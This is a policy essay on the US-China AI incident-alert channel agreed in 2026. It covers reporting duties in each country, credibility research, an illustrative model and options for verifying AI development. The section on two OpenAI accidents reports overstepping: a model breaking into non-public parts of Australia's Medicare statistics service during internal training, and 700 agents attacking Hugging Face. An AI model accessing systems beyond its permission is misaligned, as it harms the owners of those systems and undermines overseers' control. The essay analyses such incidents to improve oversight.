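American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House security staff took part. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The meeting ended without a joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

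The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides would draw up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The two sides also discussed a regular AI dialogue but did not formally create one (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

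On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said export controls on AI chips were off the agenda, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad". The Chinese state news agency said they had covered AI, but its report did not mention the American proposal.

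China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials had taken over AI talks, which diplomats handled in 2024. He Lifeng and Bessent are close to their presidents, which probably helped them reach an agreement within a week. But neither the Treasury nor China's commerce ministry investigates AI accidents, so both would depend on other agencies for the facts.

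The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) suggests another reason for the speed. Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst spotted the mistake. The commentary notes the timing but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two events. The near miss would have been an easy case for the channel, because the American military had the facts and could have explained them to Beijing without asking a company.

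Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and each gives the channel one sentence. The White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence) where the Chinese text had "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI accident that looked like a cyber attack could fall under both arrangements, and the statements do not specify which one officials should use.

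Trump was less enthusiastic about the subject in public. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that, on the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as America's guardrail.

### Bessent's November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave a fuller account of the American plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge. EconoTimes' summary of the speech, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel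 for Advanced Models* (2026), says either government could use the channel to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models.

The phrase "its own models" suits a closed system that OpenAI runs on its own servers better than it suits China's open-weight models. Someone in a third country could download an open-weight model and lose control of it without the developer or Beijing hearing about it.

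Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but did not mention the incident channel in the remarks AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

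It is unclear whether the separate AI round promised for November took place. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced any results since. The leaders' meeting may have replaced the round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

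### What the governments have not settled

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the November round of talks might settle (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that September's talks left too little time for specifics. The table compares the list with what American officials have said.

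| Question | American officials | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|
| What is a reportable incident? | A serious one involving a country's own models, or one that affects national security | The two sides must first define "major risk" and severe loss of control |
| How soon must a government report it? | Quickly, with no stated deadline | Within an agreed time |
| What must the alert contain? | Not stated | The two sides should agree which information to share |
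| What if a government fails to report? | Not stated | There should be some consequence |

The Chinese list is stricter than the American proposal. Beijing may sincerely want stricter terms, but a deadline would also be easier for Beijing to meet, because Chinese law already requires companies to report many incidents to officials. Washington would be promising to pass on information that American companies are not required to give it.

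Neither government had named the channel's staff by mid-November, and EconoTimes reported that neither had explained what the other side should do after receiving an alert. EconoTimes also cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Huxiu adds that the two sides disagree over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing does not want Washington to decide alone.

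Nuclear safety offers one model for a threshold. Under a 1986 convention that both countries have joined, a state must notify others of an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The duty covers company-run facilities as well as the state's own. It helps that neighbours can often detect the radiation themselves, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, the accident that led to the convention. Computer intrusions also cross borders, but the affected country may not notice them or may be unable to tell who was responsible.

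The channel also has no agreed role for companies. Stanciuc recounts a Nikkei report from before the New York talks that the American side wanted to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This would fit the "self-policing" that Trump praised in the September accord, because the companies would do much of the work. American developers have shown some interest. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and add ways to verify each other's commitments before building a global alert system.

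Direct sharing between American and Chinese laboratories would be hard to arrange. China's rules bar developers from giving most foreigners the details of software flaws. Two Chinese ministries have also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, partly to keep AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. The ministries say they would still allow normal international exchanges, but a cautious laboratory would probably ask permission first. American companies may not want to send security information to competitors that the US government accuses of copying American models.

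Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Abiri suggests that the governments then discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules might prevent some accidents, while an alert can only limit the damage. But the Medicare breach happened during an internal exercise, so rules that applied only at release might have come too late to prevent it.

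### Two OpenAI accidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during internal training and evaluation. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

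OpenAI was running the exercise, so it was better placed than anyone to notice the breach. It is less clear when its staff understood what had happened, or whether any American official heard before the Australian government did. If the staff understood in June, Australia lost about three months when it could have been checking its systems. If they found the breach later by going through old records, a rule requiring prompt reports would not have helped in June.

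No federal law obliged OpenAI to tell Washington about the incident. No published term of its testing agreement with CAISI requires it to report accidents. California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe, but a breach of a statistics portal would probably not qualify. American data-breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the breached organisation, which in this case was Australian and did not know it had been breached.

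Washington had no clear duty to warn Canberra either. In 2015 a UN expert group with American and Chinese members agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. A government that has heard nothing from its companies can say it has kept to the norm, because the norm covers only what a state knowingly allows. If Australia, one of America's closest intelligence partners, had to wait until September, China could hardly expect to hear sooner.

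If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's portal instead, Chinese security staff might have traced the intrusion to an American company that also works for the Pentagon, and suspected espionage. American officials who had heard nothing from OpenAI could not have told them it was an accident. Even if OpenAI had told Washington in June, officials might have decided that an intrusion with minor effects was not a national security event and not alerted China. A threshold based on damage would therefore miss some of the accidents most likely to look like attacks. Reporting any intrusion into another government's systems would be safer, even though some alerts would be trivial.

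Lim and Kok report that the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. OpenAI's researchers later traced the problem to early May, but that does not show that anyone at the company understood the danger then.

Hugging Face found out about the attack without OpenAI's help, because it had to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff first tried closed American models, but safeguards kept the models from helping. The staff then fought off the attack with an open Chinese model, according to Roytburg.

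Chinese officials would have had good reason to ask whether the agents in this attack had altered any Chinese models, since developers including DeepSeek and Alibaba distribute their open models through Hugging Face. The people who could answer worked for two private companies. An American official who received the question through the channel would have needed to reach both companies quickly and persuade them to share what they knew.

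### The same accident at a Chinese developer

If a developer in Hangzhou were testing an unreleased agent and it broke into a health statistics portal run by an American state, the company's engineers might miss the break-in, as OpenAI's may have. If they noticed it, they would face reporting duties that OpenAI did not.

The first duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, most companies have four hours to report the more serious incidents to the CAC's provincial office, which must quickly pass the most serious ones to Beijing. The rules grade incidents largely by their effects, such as the number of people affected or the money lost. The company might argue that a small intrusion abroad falls below the threshold, but a cautious manager would probably report it anyway to stay on good terms with the CAC.

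If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the company would probably have to file a second report, on the flaw, with China's industry ministry within two days. The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, can see those reports. The company could warn the software's maker, but it could not give the details to the American state that ran the portal. The intelligence agency might therefore learn how to enter the portal before the American state knew that anyone had been inside.

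Under China's published rules, the report goes to Chinese officials, but no rule appears to oblige them to inform a foreign government. The CAC would probably know most about the incident, but He Lifeng's trade team negotiated the channel, and the Foreign Ministry normally speaks to other governments. Beijing has not publicly named an office to coordinate the three. The Ministry of State Security might object to an alert that revealed a useful flaw. A matter this sensitive would probably go to senior leaders, who could alert Washington the same day or decide to say nothing.

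A Chinese developer would have little room to act on its own. OpenAI could publish an account of the Medicare breach when it chose, but a Chinese company would first have to consider the rules on software flaws and state secrets, and whether officials wanted the incident made public.

A long silence after an AI incident could therefore have different causes in the two countries. An American company might not yet have told its government, while Chinese officials might already know and be deciding what to do. A foreign government could not tell which had happened, and would be inclined to blame the state in either case.

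### The accusation of 8 September

American agencies had drawn much the same conclusion about China twelve days before the New York talks. On 8 September three of them, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. They alleged that the companies had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Lim and Kok report that the agencies judged the companies had likely acted with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation "groundless" but still attended the talks.

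Saying that Beijing knew about the copying is a weaker charge than saying it directed it, because international law generally treats a company's conduct as the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The weaker charge is plausible. The CAC can ask developers of public chatbots where their training data came from, and American officials had complained about copying for months, so Beijing must at least have known of the allegation. But a company can collect a rival model's answers through ordinary-looking customer accounts, and its routine filings to Chinese regulators would not necessarily reveal this. The charge therefore needs evidence that officials knew about these particular campaigns, beyond the fact that Chinese law allowed them to ask.

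Even if a Chinese company must by law give the state whatever it demands, the state may not know what the company is doing, and if it has not intervened, that does not necessarily mean it approves. The state's legal power makes it easy for American officials to assume otherwise.

Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to the United States. In June, the month of the Medicare breach, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to two models within hours. A suspicious Chinese official might conclude that a government with such power must also have known about OpenAI's agents and let them continue. US officials could reasonably reply that no law required OpenAI to tell them, but they give little credence to Chinese officials who say they did not know about something.

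This way of assigning blame gives both governments a reason not to use the channel. If Beijing reported that a DeepSeek model had entered an American network, Washington would have new evidence against a company already accused of acting with official knowledge. The two sides could agree that an alert is not an admission of responsibility. Officials would then find it easier to report an accident, but members of Congress could still demand sanctions once they heard about it.

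### Trust and earlier hotlines

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks the channel can work without strategic trust, because the two governments only need to accept that they are vulnerable to the same accidents. He told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, also welcomed the talks but expects substance "only after mutual trust is built".

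Which of them is right depends on the message. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a particular Chinese server, Chinese engineers could examine the server themselves. Sun's argument holds for alerts like this. But if Washington said the intrusion was an accident rather than espionage, the engineers could check much less, because an accident and espionage might leave the same traces. China would then need either some trust or access to OpenAI's own records.

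Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, regards the channel as a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily set up. But he doubts they will use it effectively, and he expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage. The plan also lacks private-sector involvement. The OpenAI incidents support that concern, because a hotline between two governments is of little use when the only people who understand the accident work for a company.

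The record of earlier hotlines is also discouraging. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the American defence secretary's call.

An AI channel could fail for the same reason, or because the person who answers has neither the facts nor the authority to share them. Each government could reduce that second risk by naming staff who may share basic facts without waiting for their leaders, and by getting companies to provide a contact available at any hour. The two sides could also send regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow do on the hotline they set up in 1963. A practice alert based on the Medicare breach would quickly show whether American officials could get an answer from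 OpenAI, and whether Chinese officials could get permission to reply.

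## Does legal power over firms make a government's assurances more believable?

If the incident channel goes unused for six months, Washington and Beijing will each have to interpret the other's silence. A government with legal power over AI companies is more likely to learn of an accident, but it can also keep it secret more easily.

### The arguments for compulsion and for contracts

If officials can legally give a company orders and punish refusal, they can keep their promises to a rival about that company. A government that relies on consent may break its word because one developer refuses. Compulsion also applies to the developer least willing to cooperate, which is probably the one a rival worries about most.

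A state that can order a company to report an accident can usually also order it to keep quiet or to confirm a false account. The company's agreement with the government's account therefore proves nothing to a rival state, even if the government is honest.

The case for contracts is that a company free to refuse its government is usually also free to contradict it. If the White House told Beijing that no American model had escaped, an engineer who knew otherwise could call a newspaper, and a victim could sue and obtain the company's records. Knowing this gives officials a reason not to lie. The risk of exposure is real, since Anthropic publicly described the June export order the day it arrived.

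Legal power over a firm only helps if somebody there knows about the problem and is willing to talk. Perhaps five engineers understand what a model did in a test, and they may own shares in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised it. A government that depends on such a company may pass on a false denial in good faith.

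### What research on credibility supports

The best-known evidence that openness helps comes from research on military threats. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) compares two theories about democracies. According to the first, war does elected leaders serious political damage, so rivals should doubt their threats and resist more often. According to the second, open politics reveals what a government intends. A bluffing leader has to worry that the opposition will announce that the country does not want to fight, and if the opposition supports the threat, the rival has good reason to believe it. Rivals should therefore resist less often.

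Schultz studied how states responded to military challenges between 1816 and 1980. States were less likely to respond with force when the challenger was a democracy, and the difference was about as large as that between facing a minor power and facing a major power.

The reasoning applies to AI companies better than the statistics do. Schultz argues that a government with open competitors is "not the lone voice of the state", and an independent developer is another such voice. But a developer has less reason to contradict the government than an opposition party, which can win votes by doing so. A developer that contradicts Washington about its own accident gets bad publicity and perhaps loses a contract. Competitors, former employees and victims have better motives to speak, though they usually know less.

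Other researchers also doubt the statistics. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data sets scholars use most often and found few successful democratic threats. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argue that democracies also differ from one another. Voters learn of a foreign policy failure only if an opposition exposes it and the news reaches them, which happens more often under electoral systems that produce more major parties. By that measure, voters in the United States, which has two major parties, are less likely to learn of such failures than voters in many European democracies.

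Autocrats can face accountability too. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that a leader's threats are believable if people inside the regime could remove the leader for backing down, and if foreigners can see this. Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, the secret police, which he did not personally control. Weeks examined disputes from 1946 to 1999 and found that single-party states met resistance about as rarely as democracies, with an estimated probability of around 27 percent. The estimate was 48 percent for regimes in which one ruler controls the security services and senior appointments.

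China is a single-party state, but Xi Jinping has abolished the presidential term limit and purged senior generals, so it is debatable which of these groups it now resembles. Even on the more favourable reading, the finding implies only that accountability within the elite can make Beijing's promises more reliable, and such accountability does little for its denials. Senior Party members might punish a leader whose broken promise brought on sanctions, but they would have little reason to tell Americans that an accident report was false, and some of them might have approved it.

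All of this research concerns threats. Reassurance is harder because a hostile state gains by looking harmless, so it will copy any friendly gesture that requires little sacrifice. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, uses game theory to show when states can overcome this problem. A trustworthy state has to make a sacrifice large enough that an untrustworthy one would not make it. That is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The standard example is Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would hardly have done. In laboratory experiments reported in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, signals affected players' behaviour in the direction Kydd's theory predicts.

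By Kydd's standard, a law requiring Chinese developers to report accidents to Beijing should do little to reassure Washington, because a government that planned to hide accidents would want the reports just as much. A law letting developers publish accident reports without permission would be much more reassuring, because it would hurt a government with something to hide. The United States might take a comparable step by barring its agencies from classifying or suppressing reports of accidents that harmed another country.

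*Costly Concealment* (2022) applies similar reasoning to silence, using Germany's behaviour in the crisis before the First World War as its case. Hiding a hostile policy leads to bad planning, because officials have to limit who knows about it. A rival can take some comfort when a state shows no sign of hostility, provided the signs would have been difficult to hide. Similarly, six months without a report on the incident channel is more reassuring from a country where accidents are hard to conceal.

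Power can also directly weaken an assurance. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A history of restraint made the promises more believable. The experiment varied China's power relative to the United States, not its legal power over companies, so the parallel is loose. Still, if Beijing promises not to take what a developer has, the promise's credibility must depend largely on whether Beijing has refrained from doing so in the past.

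These theories leave out a government that has nothing to hide and still refuses inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain such refusals with a formal model in which one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough that cheating is not worth the risk, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections works only if some level of access meets both conditions. If inspectors could learn nothing of military value except whether the other state was arming, such a level would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

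Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. American analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so finding no direct evidence of more did little to reassure them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 war.

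They expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press, where civilian companies run the relevant sites, than for one where the government controls the press and the armed forces run the sites. This would seem to favour the United States, except that a frontier developer's most valuable secrets, its models' weights and training methods, are on the same computers that an inspector would want to examine. An inspector who got hold of the weights would have the model itself, which makes the risk greater than at a missile base, where an inspector cannot leave with a missile. Some American developers also do classified work, so their laboratories are not purely civilian sites.

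### An illustrative model

A simple calculation can show how knowledge, honesty and leaks combine. The numbers are invented and do not estimate how either country behaves.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a country's AI companies have a serious problem in a given six-month period. The government learns of a problem with probability k and, once it knows, tells the rival with probability h. Separately, the news leaks with probability l, through an employee, a journalist or a victim. Nobody reports a problem that did not happen. The rival hears nothing about a real problem only if both routes fail, which has probability (1 − kh)(1 − l).

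If a country relies mostly on contracts, with k at 0.5, h at 0.7 and l at 0.4, the probability of silence given a problem is 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.39. In 1,000 periods, 200 would include a problem, and the rival would hear nothing in 78 of those. It would also hear nothing in the 800 periods without a problem. So 78 of the 878 silent periods would include a problem, and silence lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

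| Imagined system | k | h | l | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly contracts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Strong compulsion, seldom tells the rival | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 14.5% |
| Strong compulsion, usually tells the rival | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Contracts plus a law requiring reports | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5% |
| The same law plus a gag on companies | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 8% |

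The government in the second row knows about nearly every problem, yet its silence is less reassuring than that of the government in the first row, which misses half of them. Perfect knowledge would lower the second government's figure only from 14.5 percent to 14.3. The formula multiplies k by h, so better knowledge does little for the rival if the government seldom shares it.

With k at 0.95 and l at 0.05, strong compulsion reassures a rival better than the contract system if h is above about 0.62, meaning the rival believes the government would pass on more than roughly six in ten of the problems it knew about. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a record on the new channel from which to judge how many it would pass on.

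The last two rows separate the power to demand a report from the power to silence the company. A reporting law that raises k to 0.9 cuts the remaining doubt from 9 percent to 5. If the law also gagged companies and reduced leaks to 0.05, the doubt would rise back to 8 percent, and the rival would lose most of the benefit even though the government would know just as much.

The model treats honesty as a fixed number, but a government is probably most tempted to hide the worst accidents. An average h of 0.8 could describe a state that reports every minor fault and conceals a serious accident. The model also treats leaks as independent of what officials do. A government that expects the news to get out has good reason to report it first, so a higher l should raise h too. By leaving out this effect, the model understates how useful leaks are.

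Assuming no false alarms, on the other hand, favours the open system. A country with a free press and competing companies produces rumours, and a rival has to spend time checking them. The model also leaves out delay, although an alert after three months may be useless to the victim. It gives both systems the same 20 percent starting risk, although strict regulation might prevent some accidents. Its biggest omission is promises about what companies will do next, because it covers only reports of what has already happened. The strongest argument for compulsion concerns those promises, since a leak cannot stop a developer from releasing an AI model.

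### Chemical plants and biology laboratories

The United States has already passed a law to let international inspectors into private factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. Many of these plants belong to companies that have never made a weapon. Congress passed the law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, in October 1998, about eighteen months after the treaty became binding on the United States.

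Under the Act, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent. The owner may refuse for any reason, according to a summary of the rules in PolicyRisk's *Warrants*. For a routine inspection, the government can then ask a judge for an administrative search warrant. It must show the judge the reasons the international inspectors gave for choosing the site. Under the U.S. Code, which now includes the Act, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the government swears to a list of facts, beginning with the treaty being in force for the United States. Wilfully refusing entry to an authorised inspection is then unlawful.

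Another country can also request a "challenge" inspection of a site where it suspects cheating. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which is harder to get. The Act bars the government from requiring a company to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a federal contract. Applied to AI companies, that rule would remove some of the pressure behind supposedly voluntary access.

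The exemptions are large. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives governments no such right, and arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy the exemption. The Senate also insisted that samples taken in the United States not go to laboratories abroad. If Congress passed a similar law for AI with the same exemption, a president could block inspections of a laboratory that tests models for the NSA, which is probably where Chinese inspectors would most want to go.

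The Act still shows that a democracy can combine compelled access with independent courts and companies that can speak for themselves. It helped that the main trade association of American chemical makers supported the treaty and had worked with negotiators on protecting trade secrets, and that inspectors knew which chemicals and equipment to look for.

Three years later Washington rejected a similar arrangement for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and governments had spent seven years negotiating one. The draft had reached 210 pages, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments in Geneva that the United States could not support it. His main objections were that the protocol would not make it easier to verify that countries were complying, and that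 it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to the text in Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The government wanted alternatives that would also protect its defences against germ warfare and existing export controls, according to Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*.

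In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley argued that the protocol failed both conditions, because inspectors would see too little to catch a cheat but enough to learn secrets. That can be true of biology, where a small team can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment. But no other country at the talks took the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have embraced the protocol. The technical difficulty was real, but a different president might have accepted the protocol despite it.

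AI development resembles both industries. A large data centre, like a chemical plant, is easy to find and has equipment that an inspector can count. The work inside is more like biology, since the same computers can run a customer-service chatbot or search for ways into a foreign power grid. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technologies are hardest to control when their military uses look like civilian ones and they have spread widely through both the economy and the armed forces. AI increasingly meets both conditions.

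### Verification that relies less on either legal system

The two governments could start by exchanging lists of their largest AI data centres, with the number of chips in each. Satellites can see the buildings and their power supplies, so each side could check part of the other's list. Data centres share some of the advantage that large warships had for arms control between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman found that the great powers limited those ships because spies could reliably track shipbuilding, while they could not agree on limits for armies or air forces.

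Chip makers' records would provide another check. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control each have six to 59 manufacturers. A registry that gave every advanced chip an identity number could show whether a country's declared data centres accounted for the chips it had bought. The registry would miss smuggled chips. *The Closing Window* adds that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect, or refuse to declare those at military sites.

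A list of buildings does not show what the computers in them are doing, so technical verification would try to find out. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. This partly meets Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, since it can expose cheating without revealing the developer's methods.

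*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Investigators would also interview researchers and hear from whistleblowers. The two countries would each run their own checks, so neither would depend on the other's reports.

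The proposal aims to stop the development of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They also accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A less ambitious agreement could use the same verification methods without the ban, but it would have the same weaknesses. *The Closing Window* warns that a state might tamper with the monitoring equipment, and that a rival's suspicion of tampering alone could ruin the agreement. As a last resort, a country could switch off its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, but it would lose the use of those chips.

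Monitoring also works much better before a model exists than afterwards. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If Beijing agreed to delete a dangerous model and did so, it might still be unable to prove that no copy survived. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of somewhere between three and 60 each year, so any limit based on computing power would need frequent revision.

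None of these methods would have caught OpenAI's Medicare breach, because a chip monitor would have recorded legitimate work. Someone would have had to read the logs to learn what the model did.

After an alert, an auditor whom both governments accepted could examine the developer's records and tell the other government only whether the company's account was accurate. The auditors required by the September accord would not be enough for Beijing, because the American companies choose them. Beijing would be more likely to accept a joint panel or an international body with staff from both countries. Either would need to keep what it saw confidential, as international nuclear inspectors do with intelligence that governments give them. But the more evidence it kept secret, the more both governments would have to trust its conclusions.

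China has accepted something similar in finance. For years it refused to let American regulators inspect the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors began work in Hong Kong, and in December the US accounting regulator announced that it had obtained full access. Beijing can evidently relax its disclosure rules when it has enough to gain. But Congress could withhold access to a valuable stock market, and audit papers are less sensitive than an unreleased AI model.

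Belfield's equivalent for AI would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. That would give Beijing a reason to agree. But Washington has kept chip exports out of the AI talks, and the offer will lose value as China makes better chips of its own.

Even the best technical checks would need some help from domestic law. A shared auditor, like the engineers at Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain, could not know what a state might later order a company to do. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter privately owned American data centres over the owner's objection, which would probably take an act of Congress like the one for chemical plants. In China, inspectors would need exemptions from laws restricting what companies may tell foreigners, and developers' staff would need protection from prosecution for answering inspectors' questions.
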